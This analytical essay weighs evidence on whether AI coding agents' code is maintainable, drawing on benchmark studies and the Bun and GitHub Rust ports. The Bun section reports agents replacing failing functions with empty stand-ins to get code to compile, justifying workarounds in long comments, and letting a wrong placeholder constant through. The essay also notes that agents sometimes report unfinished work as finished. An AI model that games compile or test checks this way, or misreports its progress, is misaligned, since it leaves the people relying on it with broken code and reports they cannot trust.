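Maintainers wrote down their standards specifically for FrontierCode, but in most projects the standards are scattered across years of review comments. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract design rules from past reviews in six projects, along with the conditions under which each rule applies. Human annotators then decided which rules were relevant to which benchmark issues, and kept 1,787 rule-issue pairs covering 495 issues.

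One rule comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its function for locking a file should report failure only if another program already holds the lock. In outline:

```python
try:
    take_lock(file)
except BlockingIOError:     # another program has the lock
    return False
```

The agent's patch caught `OSError` instead, a much wider class of errors, so an unrelated fault would also look like a file in use. This is a milder form of the catch-all handler.

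Three language models compared each patch with each rule and voted on whether the patch satisfied it, violated it or fell outside it. The first three rows below are for issues from SWE-bench Verified and the last two for SWE-Bench Pro:

| Agent and model | Passed the tests | Satisfied every rule that applied | Violated at least one | No rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingxi, Kimi-K2 | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% |
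| Sonar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 21.0% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi-K2 | 18.2% | 40.7% | 43.1% | 16.2% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.7% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 12.7% |

Violations of the design rules are common enough to matter, at well over a third of all patches in every row of the table. But Yu and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that fewer than half of the resolved issues fully satisfied the rules. They count patches that no rule applied to as failures, and even by that count, the share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro was 53%.

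More importantly, passing the tests and following the rules were almost unrelated. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests more than twice as often as Kimi-K2 but violated rules only slightly less often. Within each model's patches, those that passed the tests were not significantly more likely to follow the rules. This fits METR's finding that a higher test score can come with worse code.

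Yu and colleagues tested whether the agents broke the rules only because they didn't know them. They gave the agents the rules for each issue and told them to revise their patches. Violations fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so ignorance explains some of the violations, but most remained. Every model except GPT-5 also passed fewer tests after revising.

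### How far reviewers agree

All these results depend on human judgment, and the judges do not always agree. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of human patches that their own projects had accepted. They rated the average human patch about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so the disagreement was mostly about minor issues. METR did not directly measure how often two maintainers agree, because the two from scikit-learn reviewed different patches. Lu and colleagues' launch post does not report this figure either. Their task authors tested the rubrics by trying to cheat them and by trying to write valid solutions that the rubrics would wrongly fail, but each task's rubric still reflects a particular maintainer's view of what should block a merge.

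Yu and colleagues used three models as judges and report that at least two of them agreed 95% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because three judges choosing at random among the three possible verdicts would reach that level of agreement 78% of the time. A better test compares the models' verdict with that of two human experts on a sample of 318 patches, where the two verdicts matched in 80.8% of cases. Yu and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.79 for this comparison, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That value looks too high, because if people and models use the three verdicts in similar proportions, 80.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of at most about 0.71.

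An error rate of about one in five verdicts is low enough to support the broad finding that violations are common, but too high to reliably rank models that differ by a few points, such as Sonar and Live-SWE-agent in the table.

Models may also be more lenient than people. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, software engineers and AI agents both examined the suspicious tasks. The engineers marked 34.1% of the benchmark as broken, and the agents marked 27.4%. The engineers were also more than twice as likely to name thin tests, which let incomplete patches through, as a task's main fault (9.4% of the benchmark against 4.1%).

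*SWE-Gate* (2026) checks each review requirement with an executable test instead of a model judge. Every task includes two working repairs, one that violates the requirement and one that meets it, to show that the test distinguishes between them. The tests give the same result every time, but the method only covers requirements that can be written as tests.

Even if every reviewer accepted a patch, it could still be wrong. Yu and colleagues describe a Django issue about duplicate results from a database. An early patch added a call to `distinct()`, which removes repeated rows. It passed the tests and the maintainers accepted it quickly, but they reverted it when it turned out to handle duplicates incorrectly with PostgreSQL. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different one. When Yu and colleagues gave the same issue to an agent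 running Gemini 3 Pro, it also used `distinct()` and passed every test in the benchmark.

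## Whether the code makes the next change harder

The most direct way to test maintainability is to give the code to someone else and ask for a further change.

### People extending AI-assisted code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this with people between October 2024 and January 2025, before coding agents were common. The 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, worked on RecipeFinder, a small Java web application.

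Phase 1 produced 76 working versions of a new feature, 39 from developers using an AI assistant and 37 from developers working without one. The most common assistants were GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and the researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. The AI group's median time was 30.7% shorter. But the developers in this group preferred to work with AI, so part of the gap may be due to differences between the developers rather than the tools.

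In Phase 2, another 75 developers each received one of the Phase 1 versions at random and had to extend it without AI.

| Result of Phase 2 | Starting from AI-assisted code | Starting from code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| CodeHealth, a static metric from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Share of lines that the tests run (median) | 70% | 70% |
| Developers' rating of their own productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

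None of these differences is statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out real ones. Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 people in Phase 2 for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They had 75, which reduced the chance to 57%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes (22%) slower. The times are also rough, because about half of all participants took breaks and many had to estimate how long they had worked.

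The Phase 2 task may have been too easy to expose poor structure. One developer said it took fewer than ten lines of code, while another treated it as a consulting job and spent 13 hours, much of it refactoring. Such differences in ambition can easily hide a moderate effect of the code itself.

The developers' changes show one possible problem. Of those who started from AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complicated function worse, usually by adding another branch for the new search option, compared with 31% of the other group. But the developers with AI-assisted code also simplified such functions more often (20% against 9%), and the two groups' average CodeHealth was almost the same. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth metric, though the comparison of times does not depend on the metric.

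Random assignment made the Phase 2 developers comparable, but not the Phase 1 developers whose code they inherited. The Phase 1 AI group included more Java beginners, for example, which could have hidden an advantage of using AI. A second analysis adjusted for skill and also found no clear effect on time.

The trial is evidence that code is not much harder to change when a person writes it with an assistant and checks it before handing it over. It is much weaker evidence about code that an agent writes on its own.

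### The same task on human and agent code

In June 2026, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* introduced CodeThread, a method for comparing the two kinds of code with an agent making the next change. It turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps:

1. The researchers delete the contents of the functions that the task concerns, leaving only their names and inputs. An agent receives a description of what each function did and writes it again.
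2. The same model then attempts the original benchmark issue twice, once on the human code and once on the rewritten code.

They keep a rewritten version only if it passes all the pass-to-pass tests and still fails all the fail-to-pass tests, so on those tests it behaves like the human code before the fix. Leaving out versions that broke old tests makes agent code look better than it would be in practice, though leaving out versions that already met part of the next request may make it look worse.

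The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the model worked on agent code instead of human code. It covers the tasks that all four models got through the filter. The task counts in the first three rows are inferred from the reported percentages.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
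| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success was lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop was 13.1 points, or 34 tasks, for GLM 4.7. The exceptions are small, since GPT-5's gain on Multilingual and Claude's gain on FeatBench are one task each. The published counts, added up for every task that any model got through the filter, give a success rate of about 53% on human code and 48% on agent code. Among the shared tasks, refactoring had the largest average drop, at 8.2 points, compared with 4.1 for bug fixes.

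In 454 cases, a model solved the issue on only one of the two versions of the code. That was the human version in 64.3% of cases, or about 292, and the agent version in about 162. Each model had only one attempt per version, and an agent can succeed or fail by luck on the same code, so many of these differences are probably due to luck. But luck should favour neither version, and there were about 130 more successes on the human code.

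#### What predicted the failures

The researchers looked for features that predicted whether human or agent code would win. None of the static metrics of the rewritten functions (cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and number of lines) predicted the winner, although the margins of error are wide enough that there could still be a moderate effect.

A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function checked its inputs or handled errors (odds ratio 1.83, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio is the odds in one situation divided by the odds in another. Suppose human code wins 60 of 100 split outcomes when the agent has left input checks and error handling alone. The odds are then 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying them by 1.83 gives about 2.75, so human code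 would win about 73 of 100 when the agent has changed either one.

One of the paper's examples is a C function called `clusterManagerMoveSlot`. This sketch follows the paper's description of it, with invented names for the smaller functions:

```c
// human version: any failure stops the operation
if (!assign_slot(node, slot, &error))
    return 0;

// agent version: some failures are printed and then ignored
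if (!assign_slot(node, slot, &error)) {
    if (!contains_known_words(error))
        return 0;
    print_error(error);
}
```

The human-written function returns 0 on every failure, so the rest of the program can detect it. The agent's version carries on after certain failures as if the step had worked. Both versions passed the existing tests. When the agent later worked on the benchmark issue, it left this behaviour in place, and a test for the new task failed because of it.

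A language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, labelled the alterations. A person checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 48 on whether the alteration concerned inputs or errors. A second model's labels gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70. Human code was also more likely to win when the task was easier for the other models, and when the agent's second patch was longer on agent code than on human code. Together, the features explained only a small part of why one version won.

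The researchers also had DeepSeek-V4 Pro examine 262 wins for human code in which the rewritten functions differed from the originals in more than style. It traced the failing test to that difference in 54 cases, or 20.6%. Luck probably explains many of the other wins, so it is more useful to compare the 54 cases with the excess of about 130 wins. They equal roughly two-fifths of that excess.

### Three changes in a row

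The first task in CodeThread is artificial, since developers rarely empty a working function and have it rewritten. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses real sequences of changes instead. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode has three tasks based on changes that the projects' developers made, in the original order.

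An agent attempts the second and third tasks of each episode twice, once starting from code that contains the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once from code that contains its own. The request and the hidden tests are the same, so the difference between the two runs measures the effect of the inherited code. The first task starts from identical code in both runs, so any difference in its results is due to chance. That difference was 1.8 points, in favour of the runs in which agents later built on their own code.

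Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with both GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, for a total of 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work, and it was lower for all ten combinations of system and model. The gap was 4.0 points at the second task and 7.2 at the third. When the tests of earlier tasks also had to pass, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%, a gap of 14.0 points. Each combination completed all three tasks without a failure in at most 24% of episodes.

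#### Where the gap comes from

The inherited code could cause trouble because it works but is hard to build on, or because it already fails a test of earlier behaviour before the agent starts the new task (an inherited test failure). Pan and colleagues separated these two cases by checking whether the agent's starting code passed the tests of all earlier tasks.

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code | Difference on the new task alone |
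|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
| Passes them and has not already solved the new task | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | −1.1 points |

"Success" here means passing the tests of the new task and of all earlier ones. Agents whose own code had passed the earlier tests did slightly better with it than with the developers' code. The difference in the last row is 2.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that this rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point. But the interval for the new task alone is −3.8 to +1.6, so a modest disadvantage is still possible there.

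The drop of 7.6 points on the new task is more informative than the 1.9% in the second row, because it shows that old faults interfered with new work. The 1.9% is weak evidence about whether agents can repair old faults, since nobody had asked them to and the failing tests were hidden from them. The figure is also low partly because of how it is scored, as an agent that solves the new task perfectly still fails if it leaves the old fault alone.

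Many of these faults were earlier tasks that the agent had failed to complete. Agents that went on to build on their own work solved, on average, about 43% of the first tasks. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. In another 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results, and in 26% it lacked a name that the tests expected or defined a function with different inputs.

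A case from python_unidiff, a library that reads lists of code changes, shows how one mistake can lead to another. The agent had to write a helper that accepts the list as a single piece of text:

```python
return cls(StringIO(data))       # developer: keeps the line endings
return cls(diff.splitlines())    # agent: drops them
```

The agent's version failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make another part of the library accept text. The agent used `StringIO` and passed when it started from the developer's code, but it reused `splitlines()` and failed again when it started from its own.

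An agent working on tangled code is more likely to break something, so poor structure may have caused some of the test failures that Pan and colleagues count separately from it. By the third task, for example, an earlier test may be failing because the code from the first task was hard to change during the second. The 619 pairs show that agents can build on their own code when it has passed its tests so far, but selecting only those pairs probably leaves out some of the agents' worst code.

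#### The missing alias in parse_crontab

Code that passes its tests can still cause trouble later, as happened in parse_crontab, a small library for reading schedules. The agent, Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Flash, had to make the library work under Python 3. The older Python 2 has a function called `xrange`, which Python 3 replaced with `range`. The developer solved this once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines that the task used. In outline:

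```python
# developer: one definition at the top of the file
if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
    _number_types = (int, float)
    xrange = range

# agent: no definition, only edits to individual lines
for tt in range(2, to_test):
    ...

# code that arrived later
for i in xrange(0, to_test):     # crashes in the agent's version
    ...
```

Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next one. The third task was to accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays. By then, the file contained new code that used `xrange` and `_number_types`, two names unrelated to the task. The agent succeeded when it started from the developer's version, but it failed eight of ten tests when it started from its own because the names did not exist there.

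Pan and colleagues say that the new code came from later commits by the project's developers. That is hard to reconcile with their rules, which carry over only the agent's own changes from one task to the next. The developers' involvement also makes the case less typical of an agent working alone, because they wrote the new code for a file that already defined both names. In a live project, a developer adding that code would probably have seen the crash and added the missing lines. Still, the agent's solution was a shortcut, because it dealt only with the lines it was working on and left the next person to solve the same problem again.

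In 36 of the 619 pairs, agents succeeded at the next task only when starting from the developers' code, and in 53 only when starting from their own. Pan and colleagues tried to predict these cases from six properties of the earlier change, such as its size and the complexity of the changed code. None was clearly linked to the 36 cases where the agent's code was the worse starting point, though with so few cases the study could easily have missed a real link. Agents tended to do better from their own code when their earlier change had touched functions that the next task also needed.

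### Up to twenty rounds of changes

Two or three steps may be too few for poor structure to matter. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows agents for longer. In each of its 100 tasks, agents start with an old version of a real Python project and develop it until it passes the tests of a later version, which is on average 233 days and 71 commits newer.

An architect agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a programmer agent edits the code to meet them. Neither agent may run the tests. A separate program runs them after each round, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

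After each round, the benchmark measures how much of the gap the agents have closed:

progress = (tests passed now − tests passed at the start) ÷ (tests the newer version passes − tests passed at the start)

If the older version passes 80 tests and the newer one passes 100, reaching 90 counts as 0.5. When the code passes fewer tests than it did at the start, the benchmark divides the loss by the starting number instead, so falling from 80 to 60 counts as −0.25.

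The overall result, called EvoScore, is a weighted average of progress over the rounds:

EvoScore = sum of (γ^round × progress after that round) ÷ sum of γ^round

Every round counts equally when γ is 1, and a higher γ gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one pair of agents has progress of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 over three rounds, and another has 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Both score 0.6 when γ is 1. When γ is 2, the improving pair scores 0.73 and the declining pair 0.47.

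Agents with poorly built code should find later changes harder, but a low score in later rounds can also have other causes. Agents usually meet the easy requirements first, and Chen and colleagues report that most progress came in the first four rounds. Nobody gave the agents a better-built version of the same project at the same point, so EvoScore cannot separate the effect of their earlier code from the difficulty of the remaining requirements. It is still useful as a measure of how well agents sustain a long project.

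Most of the 20 models tested broke at least one previously passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, broke none in more than half of the tasks. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the developers' code on tasks that the agents had completed. The agents' code scored better than the developers' on Pylint, which mostly checks surface style, for 15 of the 20 models, but it scored worse on the Maintainability Index for all 20. Chen and colleagues conclude that models have learned the visible conventions of good code better than its structure.

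That may be right, but the Maintainability Index is a weak measure of structure. The agents also changed fewer lines than the developers. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a failure to invest in structure. A simpler explanation is that the developers did several months of work, some of which the tests did not require.

### Why the two paired studies disagree

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain both compare results on the same task when it starts from human code and when it starts from agent code, but they reach different conclusions about whether agent code that passes its tests is harder to build on.

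| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work by the agent | Rewriting functions from a detailed description | One or two real changes, from a short request |
| Projects | 78, in ten programming languages | 50, all in Python, with a median of 1,744 lines |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Attempts at each task from each version | One | One |
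| Effect when the agent's code passes earlier tests | About 5 points worse | 2.7 points better, not significant |

Luck is unlikely to explain all of the difference between the two studies, because both have hundreds of pairs. The results are closer on the new task alone, where SWE-Maintain's result is consistent with a disadvantage of up to 3.8 points. But CodeThread also requires old tests to pass, so the stricter measure is the fairer comparison, and on that measure the results point in opposite directions.

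One likely reason is that the next task depends more on the agent's code in CodeThread than in SWE-Maintain. In CodeThread, the agent has rewritten the functions that the issue concerns. In SWE-Maintain, only 61% of the later tasks change a file that an earlier developer patch in the same episode also changed, and 55 of the 200 have no functional connection to the earlier work. The developers' patches had a median of 17 changed lines, so poor structure had little opportunity to build up. If agent code does make later changes harder, the effect should be easier to detect in CodeThread.

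The studies' different filters may also contribute to the difference in their results. CodeThread excludes rewritten functions that already meet part of the next request, although such a head start is one way earlier code can help. SWE-Maintain excludes only the ten cases where the agent had already solved the whole task. It found that agents did better when their earlier changes reached the functions they needed next, which suggests that partial head starts matter.

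Memory could also explain the lower success on agent code, even if that code is no harder to maintain. OpenAI found that leading models remember parts of some benchmark fixes, and a remembered fix fits the human code it came from but may not fit a rewritten version. SWE-Maintain could have the same problem, but many of its projects are small and may be less familiar to the models. However, the largest drops in CodeThread were not on SWE-bench Verified, the oldest of its four benchmarks, which counts against this explanation.

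The models may matter too. SWE-Maintain tested newer models than CodeThread, but neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. In CodeThread, GPT-5 showed almost no gap on the two largest benchmarks. A direct test would run the same models through both studies' designs, several times per task.

In both studies, the next developer was also an agent. An agent might cope well with code that a person finds confusing, or fail on code that a person would quickly understand. *Echoes of AI* had people make the next change, but it came before coding agents were common, so none of these experiments shows how people fare with code that a current agent wrote on its own.

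Pan and colleagues' results support their advice to run the tests of earlier tasks after every change. But their study covered only small projects and at most two inherited changes, which is too little to support their claim that teams can protect later maintenance without reviewing agents' code for style or structural drift. In *SlopCodeBench*, much of the duplication and branching built up over a longer series of tasks.

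### Poor maintainability or an untested bug

The altered error handling in CodeThread could be a maintainability problem, or it could be an ordinary bug that no test had caught. An invented example from the shop helps to separate the two. An agent has to rewrite the function that looks up a price:

```python
# developer's version: an unknown item raises an error
def price_of(item):
    return PRICES[item]

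# agent's version: an unknown item costs nothing
def price_of(item):
    return PRICES.get(item, 0)
```

All the tests use items that the shop sells, so both versions pass. Later the shop wants customers to see a message when an item is no longer available. A developer writes code that catches the error from `price_of` and shows the message. The agent's version never raises that error, so the customer gets the item for free.

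If the shop had always meant to refuse unknown items, the agent's version was wrong from the start, and one more test would have exposed it. The duplicated discount rule was different because both versions gave the right price for every order. Many of the alterations in CodeThread were probably bugs like the shop's, because the descriptions the agents received had sections on unusual inputs and on the errors each function should raise. The researchers call the human and agent versions functionally equivalent, but their own examples show that the versions are equivalent only on the tested inputs.

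If nobody had decided what should happen to unknown items, neither version was wrong when it was written. The agent's choice causes trouble only when later code depends on the other behaviour, so it is closer to a maintainability problem than a bug. Inventing a price also makes faults harder to trace, because the program keeps running and the mistake shows up elsewhere, such as in the month's accounts.

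Whoever makes the next change has the same extra work in both cases, but preventing it requires testing what happens when something goes wrong, not splitting up long functions or removing duplicates. The missing definition in parse_crontab is a clearer example of poor maintainability. The agent's version did what two successive tasks required, and the difference appeared only when new code needed something the developer had defined for the whole file.

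## Whether maintainability still matters when AI maintains the code

If an agent will make the next change, it may not matter whether a person would find the code confusing. The ISO standard defines maintainability in terms of the "intended maintainers", who could be agents. Some programmers go further and argue that code structure hardly matters any more.

### The case for disposable code

The argument has three premises:

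1. Agents will do the upkeep.
2. Untidy code doesn't hinder them.
3. If the code does become unworkable, agents can rewrite it cheaply.

If all three hold, time spent on structure that only helps human readers is wasted.

*What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a programmer's account of working with GPT-5.5 and 5.6, describes but does not share the most radical view, that nobody will inspect source code in future because "source code is the new assembly code". Assembly code is the low-level code that compilers generate, and few programmers read it today. But a compiler follows fixed rules, so it can generate the same program again from the readable source, which the programmer keeps. An agent can turn one request into many different programs, and the request leaves out most of the decisions recorded in the code.

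The newsletter Engineer's Codex (2026) argues in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that many good practices "were responses to the historical cost of writing software". Reusing code, for example, was often cheaper than maintaining two versions of it. Now that the cost has fallen, engineers are re-examining those practices. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), concluded from one fast rewrite that a project can change its programming language in a week or two, so even its new language, Rust, "is expendable". But he was talking about languages, and a project can change its language while keeping its structure.

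Cloudflare has come closer to acting on the argument. It had agents rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for websites, and Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* reports that the project sometimes put agents' convenience ahead of developers'. The resulting codebase was also smaller, so designing for agents did not bloat it.

The first premise is already partly true. The developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, have software that continuously feeds unusual inputs to Bun's parsers. When the software finds a bug, it passes the bug to Claude, which submits a fix that people still review.

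### Whether untidy code hinders agents

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested the second premise on 5,000 Python programs of 60 to 120 lines, all solutions to programming-contest problems. Half had a CodeHealth score of at least 9 out of 10, which counts as healthy, and half scored lower. The researchers asked models to refactor each program for maintainability, then ran its tests and counted it as broken if any failed.

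| Model | Healthy programs broken | Unhealthy programs broken | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19.3% | 27.9% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% | 24% |
| GLM-4-32B | 39.9% | 50.0% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% | 25% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 17%, not significant |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% | 27%, not significant |

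The study's headline figure of 30% comes from Qwen, the best of the five medium-sized models. Qwen broke healthy programs 31% less often than unhealthy ones, a difference of 8.6 percentage points.

Tornhill founded CodeScene, the company that employs Borg and sells CodeHealth. In a press release, the company says that AI assistants raise the risk of defects "by at least 30 percent" in unhealthy code (CodeScene, 2026). This claim is stronger than the paper's five results, which range from 17% to 45% when expressed as increases, with two below 30%. The study also counted failed tests in short contest programs, not defects in products.

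The two Anthropic set-ups had only 1,000 programs each, so the study could have missed a real effect. Claude Code broke 19 healthy programs and 26 unhealthy ones, too few to show a difference or rule one out. It also made cautious changes, mostly renaming variables and tidying the layout.

Even for the medium-sized models, the cause is uncertain. The healthy and unhealthy programs were not two versions of the same program, so the unhealthy ones may have been solving harder problems. They also needed more restructuring, and larger edits have more chances to go wrong. CodeHealth poorly predicted which individual programs would break. Even combined with length and a measure of the model's confidence, it scored 0.54 to 0.57, where guessing scores 0.5.

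Borg and colleagues acknowledge that contest code is unlike most professional code, and that they had too few programs scoring below 7 to study really bad code. Their results are therefore evidence that structure makes some difference to models, but they don't establish how much it matters to the strongest agents. CodeThread and SWE-Maintain, which had agents build on agent-written code, reach conflicting conclusions on that question.

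Tidying code may also be harder for agents than writing it. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* describes a session in which an agent took half an hour to write a few hundred lines and then four hours, with the programmer's guidance, to shorten and simplify them. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a team can't always count on a quick cleanup later.

### What the fast rewrites depended on

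Programmers have long advised against rewriting a working program. In 2000, Joel Spolsky called such a rewrite the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Sumner described how he had moved Bun from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Zig programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes.

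Sumner, who works at Anthropic, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, with up to 64 copies working at once on 535,496 lines of Zig. The work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do it.

He began by talking with the model for about three hours, which produced a guide to translating Zig into Rust. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. When the new code first went through the project's automatic checks, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23.

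Bun's tests made this possible. They contain more than a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they could run unchanged on the new version. Sumner merged the new version only after confirming that every test had passed and none had been skipped.

The agents took shortcuts. When told to get the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner noticed because he was reading the output. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the habit stopped within hours.

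One stand-in got through anyway. In outline:

```rust
// temporary value, to be replaced in a later phase
pub const BSS_OVERFLOW_BLOCK_SIZE: usize = 64;   // the Zig code used 2048
```

This cut the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. When real projects reached the new limit, Bun crashed because of an old counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. The port introduced 19 known faults, including this one, and all have since been fixed. By Sumner's count, the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

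Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects that the tests had missed the old version's bugs, so they were a poor reason to trust a million new lines. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) calls those lines unreviewed. That goes too far, since agents reviewed all of them and Sumner read many himself. The tests also only had to show that the new program behaved like the old one, which is easier than showing that it has no bugs. But Kelley is right that the tests could not cover everything, as the 19 faults confirm.

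GitHub took a slower route when it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says a rewrite of this size would have been unaffordable before agents. According to Engineer's Codex, the model use cost about $120,000 and the work took three weeks of Toub's time. The team replaced one component at a time and issued 135 releases during the rewrite, so a faulty component would show up before later ones depended on it.

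The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust, and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests over about 14.5 weeks. That averages more than 6,000 lines per pull request, far more than a reviewer can read closely. GitHub promoted the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) points out that colleagues also reviewed the port and built the parts that connect it to other languages, and that no human read all of the new code.

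Both projects were ports, meaning translations that keep a program's behaviour. Danjou argues in *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust* that agents have made ports cheap but that rewriting from scratch is as dangerous as ever. Old code contains years of fixes for odd cases, and a port carries them over. Other fast projects also had something to check against. Chacon describes in *Grit* how agents rewrote the version-control program Git until the new version passed Git's own tests. Cloudflare's Next.js project took one engineer about a week and $1,100, according to sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*, but Cloudflare listed four conditions for its success, including a well-specified interface to copy.

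Many old systems have no such checks. Lee (2026), in *What's in a codebase?*, argues that the code is the most faithful specification of a product because it is what users and engineers deal with. An agent that replaces it without good tests has to work out which oddities people rely on. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a target of a million lines per engineer per month, and calls it dangerously naive to expect a few engineers to modernise a multi-million-line codebase in months. The Bun port beat that rate, so speed alone is no longer the obstacle, but the warning still applies to systems whose behaviour nobody has written down.

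A port does not remove technical debt either. A translation that stays closer to the original is safer, but it also keeps more of the old structure. Sumner's rewrite is the one that advocates of disposable code cite most, yet he chose a close translation partly so that the people on his team could still maintain the result, and he had agents remove duplicated code before he merged it. The rewrite was also too expensive to repeat casually, since doing it weekly at the same price would cost about $8.6 million a year.

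### Why people may still need to read the code

When the shop charges a customer 170 dollars and sends an invoice for 180, someone has to find out why. An agent can look for the cause, but a person has to judge whether its explanation is right, and that is easier if the discount rule appears only once in the code. Auditors may have to inspect the code too. If the customer complains or sues, the shop has to answer for the mistake whether a person or an agent wrote the rule.

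Readable code also lets people check what an agent did. Agents sometimes report unfinished work as finished, and Sumner could spot the empty functions only because he understood the code. A team that can't read its own code depends entirely on its agent. When changes to Claude Code made it forgetful in early 2026, such a team would have had no other way to keep working.

Another model can do some of the reading. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that GitHub tested AI reviewers on 219 proposed changes to open-source projects. For $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best set-up with one model. They still missed about a third, which is a reason to keep several kinds of check. The article gives no figure for human reviewers, so they might miss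 more.

### What tests and proofs can take over

Advocates of disposable code can reply that people should check the program's behaviour and leave its text to agents. In the shop, one extra test removes much of the danger from the duplicated discount rule:

```python
for total in (50, 200, 999):
    assert amount_to_charge(total) == amount_on_invoice(total)
```

If somebody raises the discount only in the checkout, this test fails at once. A machine-checked proof could establish that the two amounts agree for every possible order. With either check, the second copy is still a small nuisance, but it is no longer a source of hidden bugs.

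But somebody has to think of the rule that the two amounts must match. The proof doesn't show that the shop wanted the discount to be 10%, or how much work the next change will take. If the shop later runs a promotion only at the checkout, the rule becomes wrong. So tests and specifications need maintenance too, and people who rely on them instead of reading the code have to be able to read them.

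Rust's protection against memory errors is a modest example of a machine-checked guarantee. About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines are in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for part of that protection. The compiler also accepted the temporary limit on file names.

### Three standards

People who disagree about whether maintainability still matters often have different standards in mind:

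| Standard | What it requires | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainable by people | A person can understand the code, explain it and change it without an agent | Payments, medical devices, security software, and open-source projects whose maintainers review every change |
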